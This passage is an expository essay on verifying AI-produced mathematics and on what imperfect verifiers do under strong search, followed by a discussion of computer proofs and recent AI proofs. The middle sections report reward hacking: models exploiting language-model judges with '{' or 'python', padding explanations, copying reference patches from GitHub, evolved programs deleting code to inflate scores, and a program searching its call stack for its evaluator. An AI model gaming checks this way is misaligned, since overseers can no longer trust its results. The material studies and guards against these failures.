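Good tests also do not prevent tampering or copying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of another coding benchmark, reports that a model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The copied patches did repair the software, so the tests were correct to pass them, but the tests could not show that the model had worked out the repair itself, which the benchmark was meant to measure. The new version disables network access and removes the project history that contains the fix. Rajan still found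 wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from it.

Even a proof assistant gives little protection if people run it carelessly. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, one of Rajan's attacks passed a Lean task with a tactic that switched off the kernel's check. Comparator's separate check would block this attack.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 mixed formalized and unformalized results. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by one unreleased model, and only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

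On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

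The three withdrawals are weaker evidence for Lean than they seem. All came from one mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a mistake placed at random would more likely than not have fallen among those without it. A better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean checks each step and rejects a proof that depends on a step with the wrong sign.

Without such a check, errors can also spread from one paper to the next. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, both unconfirmed as of October 10, and a mistake in either could invalidate it.

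They contrast this with a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The paper proves that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The theorem's statement in Lean is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so a reader who knows Lean can confirm what the theorem says without following the proof.

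Not every paper with Lean code has this advantage. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Xena reported that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main theorems. These papers count towards the 45%, but their main claims still depend on human checking.

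Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a similar warning that people still need to compare the formal statements with the papers.

### Proofs about the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proof from mathematics to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

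For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of traffic and safety rules. The world model would describe the car, the road, the weather and the people nearby. The approach does not require anyone to understand how the AI system works, as long as the proof covers what the system does.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Standard tests are at level 2. Level 9 gives a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. They want at least level 8 for strong guarantees. Even level 10 covers only what happens in the model of the physical world. Checking a cap set needs no such model, because its defining property does not depend on the physical world.

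One objection is that the proof is only as good as the model, and the world may be too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only about 37% for a million. The calculation is sound, but somebody has to estimate ε from observation, so the guarantee still depends partly on evidence like the car's million miles.

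They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world well. This does not show that people could inspect such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose describing a range of things people might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. Like interval arithmetic, this is sound if the range is wide enough, but it may reject good candidates. For example, a car might never be allowed onto the road if it had to be safe whatever other drivers did.

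Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can then criticise the assumptions and monitor whether they hold while the system is running, though an explicit assumption may still be false.

Some parts of this programme are further along than others in 2026. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues saw the difficulty of writing proofs as a serious obstacle, since proving even simple properties of software took highly specialized work, and they suggested training AI to do it. AI agents have since written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which makes that part of the plan look much more feasible. But the theorem is about numbers, and progress of this kind does not provide an accurate world model or a good specification. Even with a perfect theory of physics, we could not tell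 whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

The proposal is easier to apply where the specification is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest login systems that nobody can enter without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Even in these cases, the model has to include the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines running them.

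## What strong search does to an imperfect verifier

A verifier that seldom makes mistakes can still accept mostly wrong candidates if genuine solutions are even rarer than its mistakes. Let p be the share of candidates that are genuine solutions. Let e be the false-accept rate, the share of the remaining candidates that the verifier accepts anyway. If the verifier is complete, then out of N candidates it accepts pN genuine ones and (1 − p)eN others. The genuine share of everything it accepts is therefore

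p / (p + (1 − p)e).

Suppose one candidate in a million is genuine, so that a search through a billion candidates meets 1,000 genuine ones.

| False-accept rate e | False accepts | Genuine results per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | About 1,000,000 | About 1 |
| One in a million | About 1,000 | About 500 |
| One in a billion | About 1 | About 999 |
| Zero | None | 1,000 |

The last row shows that with an exact check, where e is zero, every accepted candidate is genuine, however rare genuine candidates are. Otherwise, e must be well below p for nearly all accepted candidates to be genuine, and p is smallest on the hardest problems.

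The effect also matters at ordinary error rates. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks in a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with reference actions, and uses a language model to compare free text such as emails. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the verifier agreed with the labels 98% of the time. It accepted 95% of the correct runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. These figures imply that about a third of the runs were correct, and that the verifier wrongly accepted only one or two of the other 300 or so. If just one run in a hundred were correct, only about two thirds of the runs accepted at the same error rates would be correct.

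### Trying again until something passes

The number of candidates, N, cancels out of the formula, so a longer search finds more accepted candidates but the genuine share stays the same. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies this to a language model that keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. With more attempts, some program is more likely to pass, but a passing program is no more likely to be correct. If a stronger model's first attempts are correct more often than a weaker model's passing programs, the weaker model cannot match the stronger model's accuracy, however many times it tries.

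Researchers tested models on two similar sets of programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They took the programs that passed the original tests and used much larger test sets to check which of those were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. The researchers also assigned a penalty to wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do damage. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts, and for a weak model it could be zero.

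There is a best number of tries because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the tests accept 2% of wrong programs. Then 98% of passing programs are correct on a task the model solves half the time, but only about a third are correct on a task it solves 1% of the time. The model usually finds a passing program for the easier task within a few tries, so passing programs found only after dozens of tries are mostly for hard tasks, and most of them are wrong.

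The gaps that Stroebl and colleagues measured may be somewhat too large, because they counted every program that failed the larger test set as wrong. Zhang's audit of MBPP confirmed only about half of such cases. The ceiling still exists whenever e is above zero, whatever its exact value.

### When the search learns

Repeated sampling leaves the model unchanged, so e stays the same for any given task. But an optimizer that learns from its scores produces more of whatever the verifier accepted, including the false accepts, so e can rise during the search. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this in learned reward models as "overoptimization", where optimizing harder against the model eventually lowers the true score.

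In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the group's average. An exploit can therefore spread if the verifier accepts it more often than the model's ordinary attempts.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. One judge accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 63% of the problems it was tested on. Before training, the small model solved hard problems in about 17% of attempts and easy ones in 76%. Answering "{" would therefore have been accepted more often than an honest attempt on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. Across seven judges, the model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12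 runs on easy ones.

The researchers had to plant the exploits by adding answers like "{" to the model's initial training examples. Without this step, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained one of the 14 kinds of exploit they were looking for, and none took hold within 300 training steps.

Exploits can also arise without anyone planting them. While training an agent against an early version of the Gaia2 verifier, Froger and colleagues found that it had learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the language model that compared free text and led it to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on the answer's style stopped the exploit. A verifier's error rate measured on ordinary runs may not hold for an agent trained against it.

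### Random and systematic errors

Two papers appear to disagree about how good a verifier has to be for training because they focused on different kinds of error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) mostly studied random errors and found that models could learn well from quite noisy rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on errors that a model can learn to trigger, and found that some verifier errors stopped progress or destroyed the model's ability.

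Plesner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on MBPP. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of attempts at one problem, deciding afresh each time the problem came up. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score was within one percentage point of its score after clean training, and with 30% it was about two points lower. Both differences are smaller than the uncertainty; at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

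Averaging explains this tolerance. Write A for the advantage of an attempt, which is how far its score lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Reversing every result turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At 20% noise this is 0.6A, so training still pushes in the right direction on average, but less strongly. At 50% the signal is zero. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent of what the model writes, and Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots.

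Egashira and colleagues put such blind spots into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors only delayed learning, as Plesner and colleagues also found. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the format, but consistently accepting certain wrong answers did lasting harm.

- When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the model learned to get close. After about 50 steps nearly every wrong answer passed, so there was little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled.
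- When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving too early.
- When the word was "python", the model began writing Python code and inventing the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one comparison, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it made more mistakes. This is plausibly because the right answer is still the safest target when errors in both directions pass, whereas a one-sided tolerance rewards aiming to that side.

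Systematic errors are not always this harmful. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP with the original tests, which accept the same wrong programs every time, and another with the larger test set. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but after 400 steps the two copies differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The share of false accepts did not grow, and the model was already writing the same wrong programs before training.

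The difference may be how widely each flaw applies. A wrong program that passes three tests on one MBPP task usually earns no reward on the next task, but writing "{" or "python" earns reward on many problems. If so, one flaw shared by many tasks would be far more dangerous than a separate flaw in each. However, Zhang's models were small and the runs were short, so stronger models might still learn to exploit leaky tests.

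### Training with the true score in view

Researchers usually cannot compute the true score of every attempt during training, so they find out about an exploit afterwards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where they can. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

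A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. Suppose the rules block every request that sends private data to an outside address. A request with those two features is blocked whatever its other eight features are, and a program can confirm this by trying every combination of the other eight. The true score combines precision (the share of named features that matter) with recall (the share of decisive features that the explanation names).

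The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and against seven degraded verifiers, for which they also recorded the exact score. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used for training | What is wrong with it | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
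| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random noise | Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Sometimes misreads the explanation | 0.865 |

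The sufficiency verifier checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision. Naming more features never makes them insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it named eight features when three settled the decision. If only those three mattered, precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, for a true score of about 0.55, but the sufficiency score was perfect. In the first run, the final sufficiency score on new cases was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

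The decision-only verifier did harm in a different way. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so every attempt in a group got the same reward and none scored above or below the average. The model therefore learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Outdated rules did no measurable harm, although removing one important rule changed about 10% of all decisions. Training compares attempts, so a verifier that gives the wrong scores can still be useful if it usually ranks the attempts correctly. The language-model judge did no harm for the same reason.

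Random noise hurt more here than in Plesner's experiments, but it also affected more of the scores. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations. With 5% noise, the true score still rose to 0.821.

The experiment covers only one kind of task and no model above 4 billion parameters, and several verifiers had only one run. When the researchers repeated it with different software and a second model, the sufficiency verifier did worse than the exact score in all ten runs, and clearly worse in seven. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.2 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

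### Programs that exploit their evaluators

Program search has the same weakness as training, even though the language model doesn't change. A program that the verifier wrongly accepts with a high score becomes the parent of later programs and can displace genuine ones.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that choose which tokens to drop from a language model's cache. The model stores data about each token, a word or part of a word, in this cache as it reads, and a long text can fill the computer's memory.

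In a test that required dropping 88% of the cache, two evolved programs scored 95.6, close to the 95.7 for keeping everything, because they had dropped nothing. The programs were supposed to put the most important tokens last and return only the end of the list, but a mutation had deleted the instruction that cut the list. The evaluator scored the model's answers without counting the tokens, so it missed the error. With the instruction restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, below the 84.6 of the researchers' best policy.

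A longer run shows how such a program can displace a genuine one. By round 1,073 the search had found a genuine program that scored 90.7 when dropping 83% of the cache, close to the researchers' best. By round 1,264 the search had discarded it, and a program that kept the whole cache had taken over. This time the deleted instruction was in code that comments marked as off limits, but nothing enforced the comments.

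Poudel and colleagues fixed this by checking one part of the objective exactly. Their evaluator now counts the tokens and rejects any program that returns the wrong number. This permanently closes the loophole, but the quality of the answers is still measured by an ordinary benchmark.

According to *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, the CloudCast program tried to find its own evaluator by searching the call stack, the chain of functions that had led to its execution. Outside the experiment, the program would have no evaluator to consult. Running candidates in a separate process would remove this access, whereas the researchers' score cap only discards results afterwards.

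### Looking for flaws before training

One remedy is to look for a verifier's flaws before an optimizer exploits them. Ray does this by fuzzing, or feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. A mathematics checker that took the first number anywhere in a response accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero.

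An optimizer can also find such flaws easily. In all 100 trials, a simple search given only the verdicts found an exploit within four tries. But Ray had planted these bugs, so the result is better evidence about crude checkers than about carefully written ones.

Fuzzing can reveal a flaw in a verifier, but it cannot show that e, the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, is low enough when solutions are rare. Rejecting all of 120 wrong answers would be weak evidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion with 95% confidence would require the verifier to reject about three billion randomly chosen wrong answers, and an optimizer's candidates would not be random. A proof that the verifier is sound covers every wrong answer, however it is chosen.

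Researchers can also try to predict which flaws a model will find. Lyu and colleagues multiply how often the judge accepts an exploit by how often the untrained model produces it. In their experiments the model wrote 256 responses per training step. If an exploit makes up 2% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it is rewarded about three times per step. If another makes up only 0.5% of responses but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it is rewarded about once, so the model should learn the first exploit sooner.

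This product identified the first exploit in all 12 runs where one took hold, while the judge's false-accept rate alone identified it in six. The product was less informative about later exploits, since in some runs a different one took over. When the researchers blocked one exploit by rule in each of four runs, training found another every time. Similarly, KataGo's defences against the cyclic attack did not protect it from new attacks.

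Zhang's audit also works before training. It collects 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts those that pass the short tests but fail the longer ones. These counts were a good predictor of where training later rewarded false accepts (rank correlation 0.80), but not of how much harm followed.

Arunkumar and colleagues instead measure how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50% for the decision-only verifier, no better than chance, 21% for the sufficiency verifier, and about 3% for the coarse categories that did little harm. They also recommend checking whether a verifier tends to score too high or too low, because verifiers that scored too high did more damage for the same amount of misranking. This audit needs an exact score, which most tasks lack. A partial substitute is to test a learned judge on similar cases with exact answers. The language-model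 judge in their experiment had passed such a test.

### Inspecting the winners

Another remedy is to inspect candidates that have already passed. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had one AI agent write programs that pack 26 circles into a square of side 1, making the sum of the radii as large as possible. A second agent looked for programs that exploited the scoring. Without the second agent, the highest recorded score was above ten billion. The sum cannot exceed 13, because no circle in the square can have a radius above 1/2.

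In two versions of the experiment, the second agent flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of the programs written by the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, and none of those written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' expectation that better optimizers find more exploits, but each version had only two runs, and the researchers do not report how often the second agent was wrong.

When the researchers replaced the inspector with a simple rule that discarded every score above 3, the stronger model's best result was 2.63599, the same as with the inspector. The rule was enough because these exploits produced absurdly high scores. It would have missed a program that gained 0.001 by overlapping two circles slightly. For circle packing, a program can check for overlaps exactly by using fractions.

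Where no exact check exists, a second imperfect one can help greatly if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Two verifiers that each accept one wrong candidate in a thousand would both accept only one in a million. If one candidate in a million is genuine, adding the second verifier would raise the genuine share of accepted candidates from about 0.1% to about 50%. But if the search uses results from both verifiers, it can find wrong candidates that both accept, much as the false Collatz proof passed two kernels by using a different bug in each. The second verifier is more useful if people keep its results out of the search and apply it only to the final candidates. It becomes less useful each time they change the search in response to what it rejects.

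An imperfect verifier can guide a search safely if an exact one checks the result. In AlphaEvolve's search for 593 spheres touching a central sphere in dimension 11, the rounded score was used only to find a candidate, and a proof settled whether a valid arrangement existed. An error in the score would have wasted computing time without producing a false theorem.

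## Verified results that are not yet understood

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. Several independent checkers accepted it within a day, but nobody could yet explain why the theorem was true. Philosophers and mathematicians have disagreed since the 1970s about how much such a result is worth.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 using a computer. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needed five colours. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. They then showed that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest, because some smaller map would also need five colours.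 The second part took more than a thousand hours of computer time, too much work for anyone to repeat by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem meant changing the concept of proof. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read and check the whole argument. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. People believed it because they trusted the machine, and Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge of the theorem rested partly on something like an experiment.

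Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the means of checking it. People need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but surveying isn't what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken checked an ordinary proof by a new method.

Tymoczko's argument depends on a sharp difference between surveying a proof, which uses reason alone, and trusting a computer, which relies on experience. Long human proofs make that difference less sharp, because mathematicians relied on experience to trust them well before they had computers. Someone who spends a hundred hours checking an argument, as Dean's flawed Jacobian proof required, relies on memory and notes, and someone who uses the 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups relies on other people. Tymoczko was still right that trust in a computer proof depends partly on evidence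 about machines, as the overflowing memory counter in Lean's runtime illustrates.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check it themselves. Anyone can rerun the check on a huge Lean proof without trusting the people who wrote it, but they still have to trust the checker.

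### Is understanding the aim?

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston took the argument about the four-colour theorem as a sign that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought the argument had little to do with doubt. He also held that mathematicians succeed to the extent that they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

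Thurston's evidence included his own early career. He had quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Some told him they were advising students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed the way he had written up his results, which gave other people theorems but little of the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others his methods.

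This is one man's account of why a field declined, but it shows how correct answers can discourage further work. Tao (2026) raised a similar worry in September about the Navier–Stokes equations. Whether their solutions can break down matters little for weather forecasting or other direct applications, so much of the question's value lies in the methods people develop to answer it. Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated answer would come in a form that kept the problem from leading to further advances.

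De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, go further and say that an answer without an intelligible proof does not solve a problem at all. They distinguish a logical proof, which a program can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that people can grasp and reuse, and say that a genuine proof is both. They add that a lack of complete logical proof also does harm. Their example is one of Thurston's own major theorems about three-dimensional spaces, which critics said hindered other mathematicians because its proofs were incomplete.

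The distinction is useful, but it is clearer to say that a problem has a valid answer that people do not yet understand than to call the problem unsolved. If "solved" required understanding, a problem would oddly stay unsolved after everyone knew the answer for certain, until enough people had followed an explanation.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, has long called the preference for human-readable proofs "human-centric bigotry". He argues that computers can establish far more than any person can follow, so mathematicians who insist on following every proof limit the subject to what people can understand. In *Theorems for a Price* (1993), he predicted that mathematicians would settle for statements that were very probably true when certainty cost too much.

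Zeilberger's premise that there can be more useful truths than humans are able to read looks much stronger in 2026 than in 1993. But his conclusion also requires that human understanding contribute little to finding further results. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao points out that AI systems learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries simplifying and reorganizing. He calls the last stage of this work canonicalization, in which mathematicians find a result's natural generality, connect it with neighbouring results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". This is good evidence that human understanding helped to produce today's systems, but weaker evidence that later systems will need it, since they could also build on formal proofs that nobody has read.

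### Explanations that came later

People have sometimes explained machine results quickly. Speyer gave a geometric explanation of the Jacobian counterexample four days after it was announced, and a "digestion" of it appeared on Tao's blog within weeks.

The substitution that shortened the determinant check, with q = 1/x and r = y + 1/x, already leads to a short explanation. Eliminating q from the formulas for A and B leaves

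Cr³ − 2r² + Br − 2A = 0.

Every point with x ≠ 0 that the map sends to (A, B, C) therefore gives a root r of this cubic. Conversely, every non-repeated root r gives exactly one such point, whose x is 2 divided by the slope of the cubic at r. Points with x = 0 fit the same pattern. They occur when C = 0, which removes the cubic's first term and sends one of its roots to infinity.

A point (x, y, z) in effect represents a cubic with one root marked, and the map keeps the cubic but drops the mark. Over the complex numbers a cubic usually has three roots, so three points usually have the same image. For the image (−1/4, 0, 0), the cubic reduces to −2r² + 1/2 = 0. Its roots are 1/2, −1/2 and infinity, which correspond to the three points in the original certificate.

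This also explains why the determinant is constant. When the coefficients of a cubic change slightly, a root that is not repeated also moves slightly, so one can track the marked root. The map therefore has an inverse near every point, and its determinant is never zero. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant. This argument explains the page of cancellations in the determinant calculation, though it does not make the counterexample any more certain.

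People took longer to understand EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture, whose equations contain many layers of "not" inside "not". Bernd Dahn reorganized the proof in 1998, and Louis Kauffman later rewrote it with a box around an expression in place of n(…), which makes the layers easier to see. These versions make the steps easier to follow, but they do less to explain why anyone would think to take them, since EQP found them by searching.

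FunSearch's programs were immediately useful to people. Its developers noticed a symmetry in one of them, which led directly to a better bound on cap sets.

The Pythagorean triples proof has no comparable idea to extract. It shows that every colouring fails by 7,825 because each of a million cases fails, but the cases don't explain why the limit is 7,825. The proof of the four-colour theorem was also hard to simplify for a long time. A 1997 proof by Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas reduced the list to 633 arrangements but still needed a computer. A short explanation may not always exist, since logicians have known since the 1930s that some theorems are easy to state but have only extremely long proofs.

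AI proofs may also be hard to read because of their structure. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs rely on. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to human proofs. The AI systems tended to build long chains from basic tools where people would cite a later, established theorem. A reader who would recognize the theorem by name has to work out that the chain establishes the same result.

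### Teaching grandmasters with AlphaZero

People can also learn from a machine without an explanation in words. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested one way of doing this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), using a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They compared the network's internal activity along the line of play it preferred with that along lines it had rejected, and searched for a direction that consistently separated the two. They compared AlphaZero's games with human games to select concepts that were likely to be new to people. They also required each concept to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve on unseen positions after training on examples of the concept.

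Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. The researchers had not given them names or rules for the concepts, so whatever they learned came from the examples.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, which is an estimate, like KataGo's evaluations in Go. The grandmasters got better at predicting a very strong player's moves, which is useful to them even though nobody has proved that those moves are best.

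### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

On November 6, 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The proof came with a complete formalization in Lean.

The conjecture is about polynomials in n variables, each 0 or 1, whose values always lie between 0 and 1. A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value tends to change when that variable flips. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, states the conjecture that if such a polynomial has degree d and constant variance, some variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(d). This bound depends on d but not on n, so the largest influence cannot become negligible just because there are many variables.

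The condition on variance is necessary. The average of n variables has degree 1, and each variable has very little influence when n is large, but the average has low variance because it is nearly always close to 1/2. A majority vote turns small differences from 1/2 into a 0 or 1, but its polynomial has a high degree.

The theorem applies to quantum computing because if a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary algorithm can find the input bit with the most influence, read it, and repeat the process with the polynomial that remains. The theorem guarantees that each bit chosen this way has enough influence to be worth reading. The ordinary algorithm can then estimate the quantum algorithm's answer on most inputs, using a number of reads that grows only as a power of T. Quantum computers therefore cannot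 answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers. Aaronson notes that most researchers already expected this.

An earlier attempt at a proof, which Aaronson wrote about in 2019, turned out to be fallacious. This time Lean had ruled out a faulty step before experts began reading. According to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), the system found a proof on the third day and then improved it twice, and every version passed the formal check. Guy Blanc, Li-Yang Tan and two colleagues, who had earlier proved a special case, began preparing a shorter account. Aaronson reports that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it, which happened within days of the formal check.

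### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood series, have real part exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. OpenAI had proved part of the hypothesis in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the full hypothesis and a generalization of it.

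The three premises of the argument from an exact check are easier to confirm for this proof than its length suggests. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in a joint statement in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On fit, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the theorem, and two tools confirmed that the proof establishes exactly that statement. On soundness, Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, as did several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs of their own soundness. On isolation, the checkers worked on an inert export, so code in the submission could not interfere with them.

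Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 modules had compiled by the evening of the announcement, and that the independent kernel Nanoda checked the exported proof in less than half an hour. A 940-page human proof of the same generalized hypothesis, by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day, after one mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that people using AI models found problems in Masullo's proof within about eight hours of its release.

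The Lean proof is much harder to follow than to check. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not release it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

People understand how the argument ends. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two familiar steps that derive the theorem from it. The estimate concerns a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to y, minus its expected size. A nontrivial zero of the zeta function with real part β greater than 1/2 would make this difference swing by about y^β. With β = 0.6 and y = 10²⁰, that is about 10¹², a hundred times as large as y^(1/2). Alpöge and Claude proved that suitable combinations of such differences stay below roughly y^(1/2) over long ranges of y,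 which rules out any such zero. A known symmetry pairs each nontrivial zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right, so there are none on the left either.

The hard part is the proof of the estimate, which uses very long chains of a construction called a theta lift and results from several areas of modern number theory. Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of three AI systems. He explains that the guide derives the hypothesis from the estimate, but reduces the estimate to 13 further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but also leaves the crucial arithmetic bound unproved. The Lean proof covers both gaps, so neither casts doubt on the theorem, but people still cannot explain this part of the proof.

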